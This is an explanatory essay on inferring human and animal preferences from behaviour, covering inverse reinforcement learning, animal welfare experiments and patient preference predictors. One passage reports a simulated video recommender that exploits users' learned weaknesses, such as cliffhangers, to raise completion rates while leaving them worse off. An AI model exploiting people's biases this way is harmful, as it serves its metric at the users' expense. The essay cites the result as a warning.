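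Kang calls the anchor a normalization, meaning that it doesn't limit which behaviour the model can fit. That is true, but the anchor can still misdescribe the person's preferences. If the planner uses "turn back" as its anchor at the gate, it will recover the original rewards in the table even if the resident hates turning back. The planner could not detect this mistake from her walks until the paths changed.

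A machine-learning alternative, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, tries to learn the split between reward and potential. Kang finds that this works only if rewards depend on situations, not actions, each action in a given situation always leads to the same next situation, the situations are connected well enough, the data covers them well enough, and training reaches an exact equilibrium. If any of these conditions fails, the ambiguity returns.

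### When the assumed rule is wrong

The noisy-choice rule treats mistakes as random, but many human mistakes are systematic. Suppose a resident resolves every morning to give up cake after supper, but eats it on 27 evenings out of 30. With β = 1, the rule scores eating the cake ln(27/3), or about 2.2, higher than abstaining. Another year of the same behavior would make the planner more certain of this preference. The planner may be right if she doesn't mean her resolutions. But if eating cake is a weakness she would gladly be rid of, the planner has recorded it as one of her values.

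*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) summarizes what is known about errors in the assumed model of behaviour. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate showed in 2022 that assuming the wrong model almost always leads to the wrong reward function. Even with unlimited data, the noisy-choice rule is guaranteed to find the best course of action only for people who take the best action more often than any other. Other researchers found that when actions vary continuously, as with the angle of a steering wheel, a tiny error in the model can produce an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred rewards.

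Some researchers have built particular biases, such as impatience or false beliefs, into the model and estimated them along with the preferences. But there are hundreds of known biases. It would be better if a system could work out from behaviour alone both what people want and how they go wrong in pursuing it.

### A slice of cake

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that no system can infer a person's preferences from her choices without further assumptions. The paper models a person as a reward function and a planner, which is everything that turns her rewards into actions, including all her biases, but an observer sees only the actions.

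Suppose a guest leaves the last slice of cake on the plate. At least three pairs of planner and reward explain this perfectly.

| How she chooses | Value of eating | Value of leaving | What a helper who believed this would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the best option | 0 | 1 | Clear the plate away |
| Always takes the worst option | 0 | −1 | Urge her to eat the cake |
| Leaves cake out of fixed habit | 0 | 0 | Whatever is convenient |

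Most people would consider none of these. They would guess that she likes cake but doesn't want to seem greedy, or that she is full. To tell these apart, they might watch what she does when she is alone or hungry. This helps them because they already assume she is roughly sensible, but the same observations don't eliminate any of the pairs in the table. If she eats the cake when alone, then the first guest values eating in private, the second hates it, and the third has a slightly more complicated habit.

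Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. Even then, any reward function fits the behaviour if it is paired with a planner that ignores the rewards and always produces the observed actions. They also show that, whatever a helper does without knowing the true reward function, its loss under at least one of the possible reward functions is half the worst possible loss.

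Potential terms are a milder problem because, within a fixed environment, adding one never changes which action is best for the person, whereas replacing R with −R reverses it.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Scientists often face similar problems, since infinitely many curves pass through any set of points, and they usually prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann test this approach using Kolmogorov complexity, which measures how complicated something is by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

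Any pair of planner and reward that fits a person's behaviour can generate that behaviour by applying the planner to the reward. So a program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. The pairs in the table come close to this minimum. The third consists of the program for her behaviour and a short instruction to ignore rewards. The first instead adds an instruction to give a reward of 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else. This makes her perfectly rational, but only by counting everything she does, including tripping on the stairs, as what she wanted.

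Reversing both signs in the first pair gives the second, and the same can be done with any pair. The correct account of a person's values and biases would be almost exactly as long as one with the opposite values and a planner that pursues the opposite of its rewards, because "choose the lowest" takes no more code than "choose the highest".

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the correct account is probably much longer than the pairs in the table, because it must include facts about people's biases that their behaviour alone doesn't settle. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to state the size of each such effect, and therefore which part of her behaviour was a mistake. They offer this argument as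 a conjecture, because proving it would require a definition of a reasonable account, which nobody has. They also concede that a programming language could be designed to make any chosen account short. But the problem of reversed signs doesn't depend on the conjecture, because even if the correct account were among the shortest, the same account with its signs reversed would be too.

### Where the missing assumptions could come from

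People judge each other's wants and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that they must share assumptions that don't come from observation. They call these normative assumptions: beliefs about which rewards are likely and about what counts as roughly rational. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give several kinds of example:

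- Someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and isn't enjoying it.
- Moral values matter more than matters of taste when the two conflict.
- An ideal version of a person's preferences would leave out her unconscious prejudices and fears.
- Some rule must say how preferences extend to situations that nobody has met before.

They compare such assumptions to the labels in a partly labelled dataset, and think a complete list would be far too complicated to write by hand. Programmers would more likely try a few, see how the system behaved, and revise them.

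The theorem shows that behaviour can't supply these assumptions, but people may not have to state them all, since some might come from general principles. On one view of the mind, wanting something partly consists in tending to pursue it, so it makes no sense to credit someone with desires that she reliably works against. The philosopher Donald Davidson defended a broader rule, the principle of charity, which says that interpreting people at all means taking them to be mostly rational. This would rule out the interpretation that the guest always takes the option she likes least, without anyone having to ask her.

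Evolution gives limited help in inferring preferences, because natural selection acts on what animals do, and an animal with reversed desires and a reversed planner would behave the same as an ordinary one. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a related idea, that apparent biases might be sensible ways of pursuing a goal with limited brainpower in the environments where humans evolved. They reply that working this out in practice looks extremely difficult, and that it wrongly assumes people's goals roughly match what evolution selects for.

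Evidence from inside the body could also break the tie, because the theorem concerns only behaviour. A brain scan might show the guest's anticipation of the cake and her alarm at the thought of taking it. To infer her preferences from the scan, the planner would still have to assume which signals reflect what she values and which reflect a bias. But that assumption might be short and general, so scientists could apply it to many people at once.

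Charity is much less useful in deciding whether the guest's fear of seeming greedy is one of her values or an obstacle to them. People disagree about such cases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a comparison in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite experiments on a famous gambling puzzle, in which participants disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Settling such questions means choosing between human standards, and general principles offer little reason to prefer one. So a few general assumptions may not need to come from people, but many of the detailed ones probably do. A system could learn these from what people say about themselves and each other, without anyone writing them out as rules, provided it assumed that people mostly mean what they say.

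### Watching people in more than one place

Observing choices in different environments can reveal which potential term is right. In the example of the walk to market, the planner could watch the resident where the path from her door loops back. If she walks it anyway, she enjoys the walk. Similarly, if the residents had a second graveyard beyond the hill, it would show which burial custom they followed.

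Earlier work showed that as few as two sufficiently different environments can identify a reward function up to a constant. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how to choose the environments, since demonstrations by skilled people are expensive. Their method first cycles through all available environments, then repeatedly picks the one expected to provide the most new information about the rewards. They prove that the worst-case loss from acting on the inferred rewards shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. In environments unlike any of those available, some loss may remain however many demonstrations the system receives.

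In one experiment, a simulated expert walked through mazes of 49 squares with rewards at three goals. When the system actively chose the mazes from the start, it did as well with 20 demonstrations as it did with 100 when it cycled through them. It often picked mazes in which walls blocked off every goal. If the expert wandered at random there, the system learned that no reachable square was worth more than another. The version that performed best in these tests skipped the initial cycling phase, which the mathematical guarantee relies on.

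The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The simulated expert follows the noisy-choice rule exactly, with a β that the system knows. Its rewards are a weighted sum of known features and stay the same everywhere. If the expert chooses less well than the system assumes, the guarantee weakens in proportion. Real people's preferences also change when they move, and a resident may come to like a walk she used to take only to get to the market.

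Even a perfect version of this method would not identify a guest who always takes the option she likes least, because in every maze she would behave exactly like a sensible guest with the opposite preferences.

### Learning the rule from known rewards

If the planner knew what some people wanted, it could learn how their behaviour related to their preferences and use that to infer what others want. Schwarzer and colleagues train a system this way, giving it examples of behaviour together with the true rewards. The system learns to predict the rewards directly, without an explicit theory of how people choose.

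Their main tests used a simulated robot arm. In one test, the demonstrator was meant to pick up an object and carry it to a goal, but only gestured towards the goal. The system learned the task well enough for a second arm to cover 82% of the distance to the goal on average, against 90% for an arm trained on the true rewards. Methods that imitated the demonstrator made no progress. The system could also learn from demonstrators that reached for the wrong place, in some tests the mirror image of the goal, as long as the error was consistent enough to correct for. These demonstrators are in effect like the guest with reversed desires, and the system could interpret their behaviour because it had seen what others like them really wanted.

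The method needed a lot of data. The standard setup had 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 situations labelled with their rewards. On a harder version of the pick-up task, with only 80 tasks and 100 labels for each, the second arm covered just 2% of the distance. The system sometimes inferred faulty rewards in situations the training data hadn't covered, and the arm could exploit these errors. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that with unlimited data the method infers rewards as well as the demonstrated behaviour allows. The proof assumes that the new demonstrators behave like those in the training data, that the model can represent the right answer, and that training finds it.

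The known rewards serve as normative assumptions here, so the method doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann. In a simulation, the programmer sets the rewards. An experimenter can come close to this by paying people to find the exit of a maze, and may learn how they plan routes and where they go wrong. But nobody has a list of true rewards for leaving cake or moving graves, and a person may make different mistakes when paid to solve a maze than when deciding where to bury her mother.

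A system that learns people's biases can exploit them. Gorman and Armstrong simulate a service that picks one video a day for each of 150 users and tries to get them to watch to the end. A version that knew both the users' preferences and their weaknesses, such as a susceptibility to cliffhangers, succeeded about 77% of the time but left users worse off than if they had done something else, with an average score of −2.4. A version that picked the video each user would like best succeeded only 46% of the time but scored about +3. These numbers depend on how the simulation was set up, so they show only that the danger is possible. Still, they are some reason to learn values as directly as possible rather than by modelling people's biases first.

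### Acting on a set of reward functions

A planner might not need to find the true reward function if it can choose an action that does reasonably well under all the reward functions it hasn't ruled out. Lazzati and Metelli treat each piece of evidence as a constraint. "She chose the best route" rules out some reward functions, and "she prefers this walk to that one" rules out others. For each possible action, the planner finds the remaining reward function that gives the greatest loss. It then takes the action for which this worst-case loss is smallest.

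Suppose the planner knows that the residents want their graves to face either east or the hill, but not which. Choosing the wrong direction would mean a loss of 10, and leaving the plots unmarked until somebody asks would mean a loss of 3 either way. The worst-case loss is 10 for either direction and 3 for waiting, so the planner waits. The worst-case loss also indicates how much the remaining ignorance matters. If it is too high, the planner needs more evidence before it acts, but if it is low, the ambiguity may not be worth resolving.

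Lazzati and Metelli turn this approach into a practical algorithm for estimating how strongly somebody prefers one way of behaving to another, and try it in a small demonstration. Their approach assigns no probabilities to reward functions, so far-fetched ones count as much as likely ones.

The cautious planner's safety depends on the true reward function being in its set, and so on the rule that links rewards to behaviour. If the planner wrongly assumes that residents always choose the best route, it may rule out the true reward function at the start and then act cautiously across a set of wrong ones. If it assumes nothing about how they choose, every reward function stays in the set. Suppose a slice of cake is worth either 1 or −1 to the guest, and the value is proportional to the amount. The cautious helper serves her half a slice. Whichever value is true, this loses half the difference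 in value between a full slice and none, in line with Armstrong and Mindermann's bound.

### Values that don't fit a utility function

All these methods assume that there is a reward function to find. Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton dispute this in their 2024 paper *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that some human values are incommensurable, meaning that they can't be measured on a common scale. A utility function gives every option a number, so it must rank one of any two options higher or rank them equal. People's preferences may be incomplete, leaving some pairs of options unranked.

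Suppose a resident has to choose between a house next to her parents' graves and a house next to her daughter's school, and can't say that either is better. If the two were exactly equal for her, an extra £100 with one of them would make her choose it. If it doesn't, no pair of numbers represents her attitude. A planner using the noisy-choice rule would see families like hers split evenly between the two houses, conclude that the houses were equally good, and expect the £100 to make families at least slightly more likely to choose the house that came with it.

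The standard defence of utility functions is that anyone without one is irrational, because a trader could lead her through a series of swaps that left her worse off. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw on work that rejects this argument, since a person with incomplete preferences can protect herself by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down. They also argue that preferences leave out much of the content of values. When a resident calls a plan disrespectful to the dead, she is describing the plan as well as judging it, but her low ranking of it records only the judgment.

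"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, such as that of an assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate and agree on these standards. On this view, inferred preferences would still be useful evidence, but not the final goal.

This objection leaves much of inverse reinforcement learning intact. A reward function can model people's choice of routes well even if no single function covers everything they care about. Where preferences are incomplete, a system could represent them with several utility functions and rank one option above another only when all of them agree. This resembles Lazzati and Metelli's set of possible rewards, but the planner should act on it differently. Their set represents what the planner doesn't know, which more evidence could reduce. The resident's uncertainty about the two houses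 may be part of what she values, in which case the planner has nothing more to discover and should leave the choice to her.

Allowing incomplete preferences also leaves Armstrong and Mindermann's problem unsolved, because it adds more possible explanations of the same behaviour. Someone who hesitates between the houses may find them incomparable, or she may have a clear preference and be bad at making decisions.

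## Beings that cannot say what they want

When people are unsure what someone wants, they can usually ask. Farmers and doctors can't ask a cow or a patient in a coma, but they still have to decide what happens to them. Animals and incapacitated patients are therefore natural tests of how much can be inferred about preferences without testimony.

### Choices, prices and places

In the simplest experiment, the choice test, an experimenter offers an animal two or more options and records which one it takes or how long it spends with each. In *Pekin ducks are motivated to lay in their preferred nest substrate*, eleven ducks could use a nest filled with sawdust or one lined with artificial turf. Over four nights they visited the sawdust nest 6.1 times on average and the turf nest 0.16 times.

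A choice test shows which option an animal prefers but not how strongly, since a duck that hardly cares and a duck that is desperate might both pick sawdust. A demand test measures strength by making the animal push a heavy door or press a lever many times to reach the option. The experimenter increases the effort required to see how long the animal keeps trying. When the ducks had to work harder to get through the door, they still spent as much time in the sawdust nest and took no longer to enter it.

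Laying hens also work hard to nest. *Welfare of broilers on farm*, a review of research on farmed chickens, ranks nesting among hens' most strongly motivated behaviours and reports that they seem to have separate motives for searching for a site and building the nest. A ready-made nest box might therefore satisfy only part of what a hen wants. Some of the evidence on nesting doesn't depend on tests with doors. *Welfare of ducks, geese and quail on farm* reports that ducks become more aggressive and their body temperature drops when they can't reach a nest.

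Researchers can't put some things an animal may want, such as relief from pain, behind a door. For these, they use conditioned place preference. They give an animal a painkiller before putting it in one chamber, and an inert injection before putting it in another that looks different. Later, they let the animal move freely between the two without any drug. If it spends more time in the chamber paired with the painkiller, they infer that the drug made it feel better. They also test healthy animals, because if the drug attracts them too, it may simply be pleasant.

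### What mink will pay for a pool

A fur farm keeps each mink in a wire cage about 90 cm long and 40 cm wide. Defenders of the practice say the animals' good health and breeding success show that they have adapted. Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough (2001), in *Frustrations of fur-farmed mink*, tested this claim by making mink work for access to things the cages lack.

Sixteen farm-raised mink each lived in an ordinary cage connected to seven compartments. One led to a pool of water 20 cm deep. Others held a raised platform, a second nest site, a plastic tunnel, toys, or objects such as traffic cones that changed every day. The seventh was empty, in case the mink just wanted more space. The doors had no extra weight in one week, and up to 1.25 kg in others. Mason and colleagues then calculated how much each compartment was worth to the mink in four ways:

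- The reservation price is the heaviest door an animal will push.
- Total expenditure is all the work it does to get in over a given time.
- Price elasticity is how steeply visits fall as the price rises. If doubling the weight halves the visits, the elasticity is −1. If it cuts them by only a tenth, the elasticity is about −0.15.
- Consumer surplus is the area under a graph of visits against price, which economists use to estimate what something is worth to a buyer.

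These can disagree, since an animal might push a very heavy door but only once a day. The pool came top on all four.

The experimenters then locked 14 of the mink out of one resource at a time for 24 hours and measured cortisol, a stress hormone, in their urine. Cortisol rose by 34% when the mink lost the pool and by 50% when they lost food, but it didn't rise when they lost the second nest or the empty compartment. Mason and colleagues reported no significant difference between the two increases, though with so few animals they could easily have missed one. They concluded that cages on fur farms cause frustration, mainly by preventing mink from swimming.

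This evidence is limited because the mink had already had a pool for six weeks. In a review of the research, Vinke (2008) agrees that most mink work hard for swimming water and that losing it can cause short-term stress in those used to it. But some mink never swim, and Vinke thinks swimming is probably not an innate need. Having a pool may instead create the desire for it. *The concept of behavioural needs in contemporary fur science* also describes mixed evidence. Demand experiments consistently show that mink value swimming highly, but other kinds of study do not. The cortisol result is therefore good evidence that mink mind losing a pool, but much weaker evidence that a mink born in a cage misses something it has never seen, which is what a farmer or regulator would need to know.

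### Horses that ask for a blanket

A demand test is slow and covers one resource at a time. In *Horses can learn to use symbols to communicate their preferences*, Mejdell, Buvik and colleagues (2016) instead taught 23 horses to make requests by touching boards with symbols meaning "blanket on", "blanket off" and "no change". Training took 10 to 15 minutes a day and used rewards, with spells of heat and cold to help the horses connect each symbol with its result. All 23 learned the task within 14 days.

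*The effect of weather conditions on the preference in horses* (Mejdell, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2019) describes 355 later tests of the same horses in a wide range of Norwegian weather. Each horse spent two hours outdoors, with or without a blanket, and then chose between "no change" and switching to the other condition.

| Weather | Horses in a blanket: tests in which they kept it | Horses without one: tests in which they asked for it |
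|---|---|---|
| Below −10 °C | 80% | 90% |
| Above 20 °C | 0% | 0% |
| Rain | 100% | 85% |
| Snow or sleet | 59% | 75% |
| No rain or snow | 59% | 43% |

A planner could have derived the general pattern from the principle that animals avoid being too hot or too cold, but the details are harder to derive. In calm, cloudy weather, horses without a blanket were as likely as not to ask for one at −2 °C. Physiology might suggest leaving blankets off until about −15 °C, the temperature at which horses used to the cold start to burn extra energy to keep warm. The horses also differed from each other. One called Alto asked for a blanket in 87.5% of his tests, and one called Maibrun in only 22.2%.

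Owners seem to both overestimate and underestimate how often their horses want blankets. Knut Bøe, who worked on both studies, said in EQUUS's *Training horses to choose their own blankets* that horses generally chose to go without a blanket more often than their owners would have wanted. But horses that went out without one, mostly because that was their owners' routine, asked for one in 59% of tests.

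The horses' requests still need interpreting. Horses wearing a blanket were evenly split between keeping it and having it removed at 6 °C, while horses without one were evenly split at −2 °C, so at temperatures in between, horses tended to keep whatever they had. Mejdell and colleagues suggest that horses ask for a change only when they are uncomfortable, and also that those without blankets may have got used to the cold. The two groups were mostly different horses, so the data can't distinguish between these explanations. The journalist Leslie Potter describes a horse named Blue that always asked for a change, apparently because he enjoyed making the humans work. He needed extra sessions of heat and cold before he took the consequences seriously. A horse whose blanket chafes can ask to have it removed, but has no symbol for a blanket that fits better.

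### Rewards inferred from movement

Inverse reinforcement learning can start from a record of animals moving freely. Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018), in *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, tried it on *C. elegans*, a tiny roundworm. They raised worms at 20 °C, some with plenty of food and some without, then tracked them for an hour on plates that were warmer at one end. The function they recovered for well-fed worms was highest at a steady 20 °C, the temperature at which the worms had eaten. Starved worms moved away from 20 °C.

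Four checks supported the result for the fed worms. A model that included how fast the temperature was changing predicted new movements better than one that included only temperature. Simulated worms following the recovered function gathered near 20 °C, as real ones do. Random wandering would not have produced the same pattern, and a second strain of worm gave similar results.

This doesn't show that a worm cares what temperature it is. The same mathematics would assign a "preference" for 20 °C to a heating system with a thermostat, so the case for sentience has to rest on other evidence, such as the traits used to estimate welfare ranges.

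Mice have goals that change from minute to minute. In *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026) analysed recordings of ten thirsty mice that spent seven hours in a dark maze. One dead end had water, but a mouse could drink there only once every 90 seconds, so after drinking it had good reason to leave. A single reward function would average the goals of seeking water and leaving, so the model uses several reward functions and estimates which one is active at each step. For example, a mouse's recent path might make "seeking water" and "going home" equally likely. If it then takes a turn that a water-seeking mouse would take 80% of the time and a homing mouse 20% of the time, the probability that it is seeking water rises from 50% to 80%. The method alternates between updating these probabilities and refitting the reward functions.

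With three reward functions, one led to the water, one led to the entrance, and one had no clear target. Sheng and colleagues call the third exploring. The estimated switches between the functions lined up with real visits to the water and the entrance, and the model predicted recordings left out of its training better than the earlier methods they compared it with. These results are reassuring, but the researchers already knew that the mice were thirsty and where the water was. They chose three functions partly because they expected two of the goals, and they named the functions themselves.

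In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Zhao and Wu (2025) studied a harder case, in which mice explored an arena with no set reward. They divided the animals' behaviour into ten types, such as grooming and sniffing, and inferred how rewarding each move from one type to the next was. They then compared the inferred rewards with dopamine recordings from part of the mice's brains. Dopamine is a chemical messenger involved in learning from reward. The correlation was about 0.3, so the inferred rewards accounted for roughly 9% of the variation in dopamine, a weak but real signal from behaviour alone. Wu and colleagues don't claim to have found the one true reward function, for the reasons that apply to any inference from choices. Even a perfect match with dopamine would mainly show what teaches a mouse to repeat an action, which may not be what the mouse enjoys.

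### What the experimenter has to guess

An animal in a choice test can only choose among the options the researchers thought to offer. Mason and colleagues based their options on the behavior of wild mink, which patrol long territories, use several nests, explore burrows and dive for prey. The test could not show whether a mink cared more about something else. Yamaguchi and colleagues faced the same problem in deciding how to describe a worm's situation. They included the rate of temperature change because earlier work had found a neuron that responds to it, and left out the worm's position on the plate because a worm can't sense that.

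Knowledge of a species suggests what might matter to it, and an experiment can test whether it does. A planner could learn whether cattle mind crowding more than cold by comparing how heavy a gate they will push open to reach a roomy, cold pen and a warm, crowded barn. But if slippery floors bother them most, and both floors are slippery, the experiment won't show it.

Animals also want things that are bad for them and don't seek some things that are good for them. A dog will eat chocolate, which is poisonous to it, and a cow would not push open a gate to get vaccinated. The dog is like Yudkowsky's Fred, who asks for the wrong box. A vet can correct for the dog's mistake because she knows what chocolate does and can see that dogs suffer when they are ill. So the dog's interest in staying well can also be inferred, but from different evidence than its choice of food.

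Experience is a harder problem because it can change the preference itself. If mink want to swim only after they have swum, someone has to decide whether to count their preferences from before or after their first swim, and more tests wouldn't settle that.

### Patients who can no longer decide

Unlike animals, most incapacitated patients could once speak, and other people like them still can. When there is no clearly best treatment, the usual rule in many countries is substituted judgement, under which a relative or other surrogate tries to decide as the patient would have. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this rule into a factual question, what the patient would have decided, and a moral claim, that the decision should follow the answer.

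Researchers test how well surrogates predict patients' choices by giving both the same imagined illnesses and comparing their answers. In a 2006 review of such studies by David Shalowitz and colleagues, surrogates were wrong about a third of the time. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* claims that they do no better than chance, but on a yes-or-no question chance would be 50%. Surrogates look worse when compared with a rule that ignores the individual patient. If 70% of people would refuse a treatment, always guessing "refuse" would be right 70% of the time.

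This is roughly the idea behind the patient preference predictor, which Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed in 2014. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, they wanted to survey large numbers of people about treatments and use characteristics such as age, religion and education to predict what a particular patient would choose. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes the first working version based on machine learning, built with data from 1,811 Swiss survey participants. At best it was right 70.6% of the time, about as good as typical surrogates or slightly better.

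*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann et al., 2024) proposed going further by training a language model on the individual's own data, which could include emails, health records and questionnaires. The team had not finished or formally tested a detailed prototype by April 2026, when they answered their critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann et al., 2026). Their best evidence that it could work comes from outside medicine. In one study they cite, a language model given interviews with people predicted their attitudes and preferences about 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. It is an open question whether a model would predict decisions about feeding tubes as well.

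*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* poses a dilemma for the proposal. If a patient left clear evidence of her wishes, nobody needs the model, and if she didn't, its answer may mislead. But many patients probably fall in between, with relevant remarks scattered over decades of messages that no relative has time to read. Earp and colleagues give the example of a man who wrote in an email that he would never want to be kept alive unable to communicate, as a friend's father had been after a stroke. A model that found the email could show it to the family, who could judge how much weight to give it.

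Such predictions are difficult to check because a patient who dies can't confirm that the decision was right, and one who recovers may have been changed by the illness. The best available substitute is to ask people about imagined scenarios, but according to a review cited in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, about 30% of patients change their end-of-life preferences in ways that are hard to predict. General principles, such as the principle that people want to survive, are a poor guide too. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* describes a study in which most seriously ill patients rated being incontinent, or needing a breathing tube to live, as equal to or worse than death.

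Some of the failures are in recording patients' wishes, not inferring them. The same paper cites a study in which the care orders in patients' records matched the patients' stated wishes only 30.2% of the time. Hospitals could have served those patients better by writing down what they said correctly.

### A correct guess and the patient's authority

Even a perfect predictor would leave an objection standing. If a surgeon correctly predicts that a conscious patient would agree to an operation, and goes ahead without asking, she has still wronged him, because the decision was his to make. Critics of the original predictor made a related point, that statistics about people of the same age and religion don't respect a patient as an individual, even when the answer is right. Two of the critics of the personalised version, Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, held that respecting a patient's autonomy also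 requires understanding the reasoning behind his preferences. (They later helped to build the Swiss prototype.)

Earp and colleagues reply that it helps to know whether Grandpa would want treatment in a coma, even if nobody knows exactly why. They add that relatives often fail to predict his wishes, let alone his reasons, and they want the model to inform the people who decide, not replace them. This seems right where the patient has left no instructions, since nobody can speak with his authority and the choice is between better and worse guesses. It does not justify predicting what a person wants when there is still time to ask him.

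A prediction can also gain some of the authority it lacks if the person reviews it while he is still well. Earp and colleagues report a suggestion by other ethicists that the model could draft an advance directive for him to correct and approve. Once he has signed it, the document is his own testimony, and the prediction has only helped him draft it.

### What came through without words

Without testimony from the animals or others of their kind, the animal experiments revealed preferences for things an animal can go to, feel and return to, such as water, warmth, a nest or a pool. They also measured some of the strength of those preferences, but only relative to other things the same animal wants. Experiments with weighted doors cannot show how a mink's wish to swim compares with a person's wish for a fur coat, which is a question about welfare ranges.

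The models that predict patients' preferences deal with choices that nobody can try out first, and they depend on words. The Swiss model learned from survey answers, and the personalised one would learn largely from what the patient had written. Without those words, doctors would have his pulse, movements and hormones. They could often tell from these that he was in pain, much as Mason and colleagues could tell that the mink were under stress, but not whether he would accept a year on a breathing tube to meet his first grandchild.

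Suppose a resident of the town were unconscious in the clinic during the move. The nurses could tell from his body whether he needed another blanket, but to learn which way he would want his mother's new grave to face, they would have to find something he had said about it or ask people who knew him.

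## Inferring unstated values from known ones

People care about far more outcomes than they act on. De Font-Reaulx values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had one there, so nobody could have learnt this by watching him. Other people can still predict it, just as he is highly confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he doesn't know, doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight.

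He calls this difficulty the value generalisation problem. A system learns how people feel about a limited set of outcomes and has to predict how they would feel about all the others, including technologies and disasters that nobody has encountered yet. The problem grows with the system's power. A program that picks the next song only needs to know about music, but the town's planner also affects people's friendships, flood risk and their children's walk to school.

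Comparing people solves part of the problem. Spotify can predict whether a listener will like a band she has never heard because it has data on many other listeners. De Font-Reaulx doubts that this works everywhere, because many values depend on personal circumstances that few others share, and an outcome that has never happened provides no other cases to learn from. He proposes predicting a person's unknown values from her known ones instead. For example, Macron's cousin presumably wants to stay healthy, and a scorpion threatens that.

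### A formula for value

De Font-Reaulx splits an outcome's value into two parts and adds them together:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

V(o) is how much an outcome o matters to the person in total. Its intrinsic value, r(o), is the part that doesn't come from anything it leads to. The xᵢ are the other outcomes that o might affect, and Impact(o, xᵢ) is what o is worth to her because of its effect on xᵢ. For a single outcome x,

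Impact(o, x) = [V(x)P(x | o) + V(not x)P(not x | o)] − [V(x)P(x | not o) + V(not x)P(not x | not o)]

P stands for the probabilities the person herself would give. The first bracket is what she can expect regarding x if o happens, and the second is what she can expect if it doesn't.

Take Miriam, his example of someone considering a flu vaccination. Suppose flu is worth −100 to her and staying healthy is worth 0. She thinks the vaccine would cut her risk of flu from 0.4 to 0.1, and the sore arm would cost her 5. With the vaccine, she expects −100 × 0.1 = −10 from flu. Without it, she expects −100 × 0.4 = −40. The impact is −10 − (−40) = 30, so

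V(vaccinated) = −5 + 30 = 25

(Strictly, the sore arm is another effect of the vaccination, but counting it in the intrinsic term gives the same answer.) A system that had never observed Miriam at a clinic could therefore predict that she would want the vaccine if it knew how she felt about flu and sore arms and what she believed about the risks.

If an earlier infection had already cut Miriam's risk to 0.1, the vaccine would not lower it further and would be worth −5 to her. The usual value function in reinforcement learning adds up everything that follows from a situation, without subtracting what would have happened anyway. It would therefore give being vaccinated −5 − 10 = −15 with or without the earlier infection, even though she has a reason to get vaccinated only if she hasn't been infected.

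A system using ordinary conditional probabilities might conclude that going to hospital is bad for one's health, because people in hospital are more likely to be ill than people at home. De Font-Reaulx would therefore use the probability of what would happen if somebody brought o about. The system also has to avoid counting an effect twice. If the −100 for flu already includes a missed week of work, the missed work can't appear again in the sum.

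### Predicting what nobody has faced

The formula is most useful for outcomes that nobody has experienced. Suppose the new town would flood if the reservoir's dam burst. No resident has lived through such a flood or mentioned one. But the planner has learned that residents value their lives, children, houses and cattle, and that a burst dam would destroy many of these, so it can predict that they would hate the flood. The prediction would hold despite large errors, such as overestimating the value of the cattle by a factor of five. De Font-Reaulx considers this good news for AI safety because a capable system should easily infer people's attitudes to catastrophes.

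The formula also separates what people want from what they believe. If Miriam wrongly thought the vaccine would raise her risk of flu to 0.6, its impact would be −60 − (−40) = −20 and its value to her −25. Given the real risks, a planner could calculate both −25 and the 25 she would arrive at if she knew those risks. It would still have to choose which to act on, as with Fred and his two boxes. De Font-Reaulx leaves that question open, giving the example of someone who smokes only because he falsely believes it hardly affects his health.

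Working backwards from a value to its reasons is harder. Suppose the planner knows that the vaccine is worth 25 to Miriam and that it cuts her risk of flu by 0.3. She may value flu at −100 and the injection at −5, or flu at −50 and the injection at 10, or she may not mind flu at all and value the injection at 25. In all three cases she will get vaccinated this winter, but if flu died out, she would still get the injection only if she enjoys it.

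*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models tend to explain a user's choices by values or by superficial features. In the paper's example, a patient keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain treatments, all of whom happen to be family doctors. An assistant could infer that she wants explanations or that she wants family doctors. In the test, a model read up to 40 choices by one user, in which a value such as avoiding harm always came with a superficial feature such as formal language. It then had to predict whether the user would choose an option with only the value or one with only the feature.

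Across nine models, the predictions followed the value only 30% of the time, well below the 50% that guessing would give. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones, and more examples made almost no difference. Telling the models to go by the underlying value raised the figure only to 33%.

This 30% shows how often the models favour one explanation when the earlier choices fit both equally well, so it is not an accuracy score. In a related check, people predicted the choice that matched the user's value 91% of the time, but the researchers had told them the value beforehand. Models also did well when they had that kind of information, so they seem to have trouble finding the value rather than applying it. The newest model dated from April 2025, and later ones may behave differently.

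### Where the reasons run out

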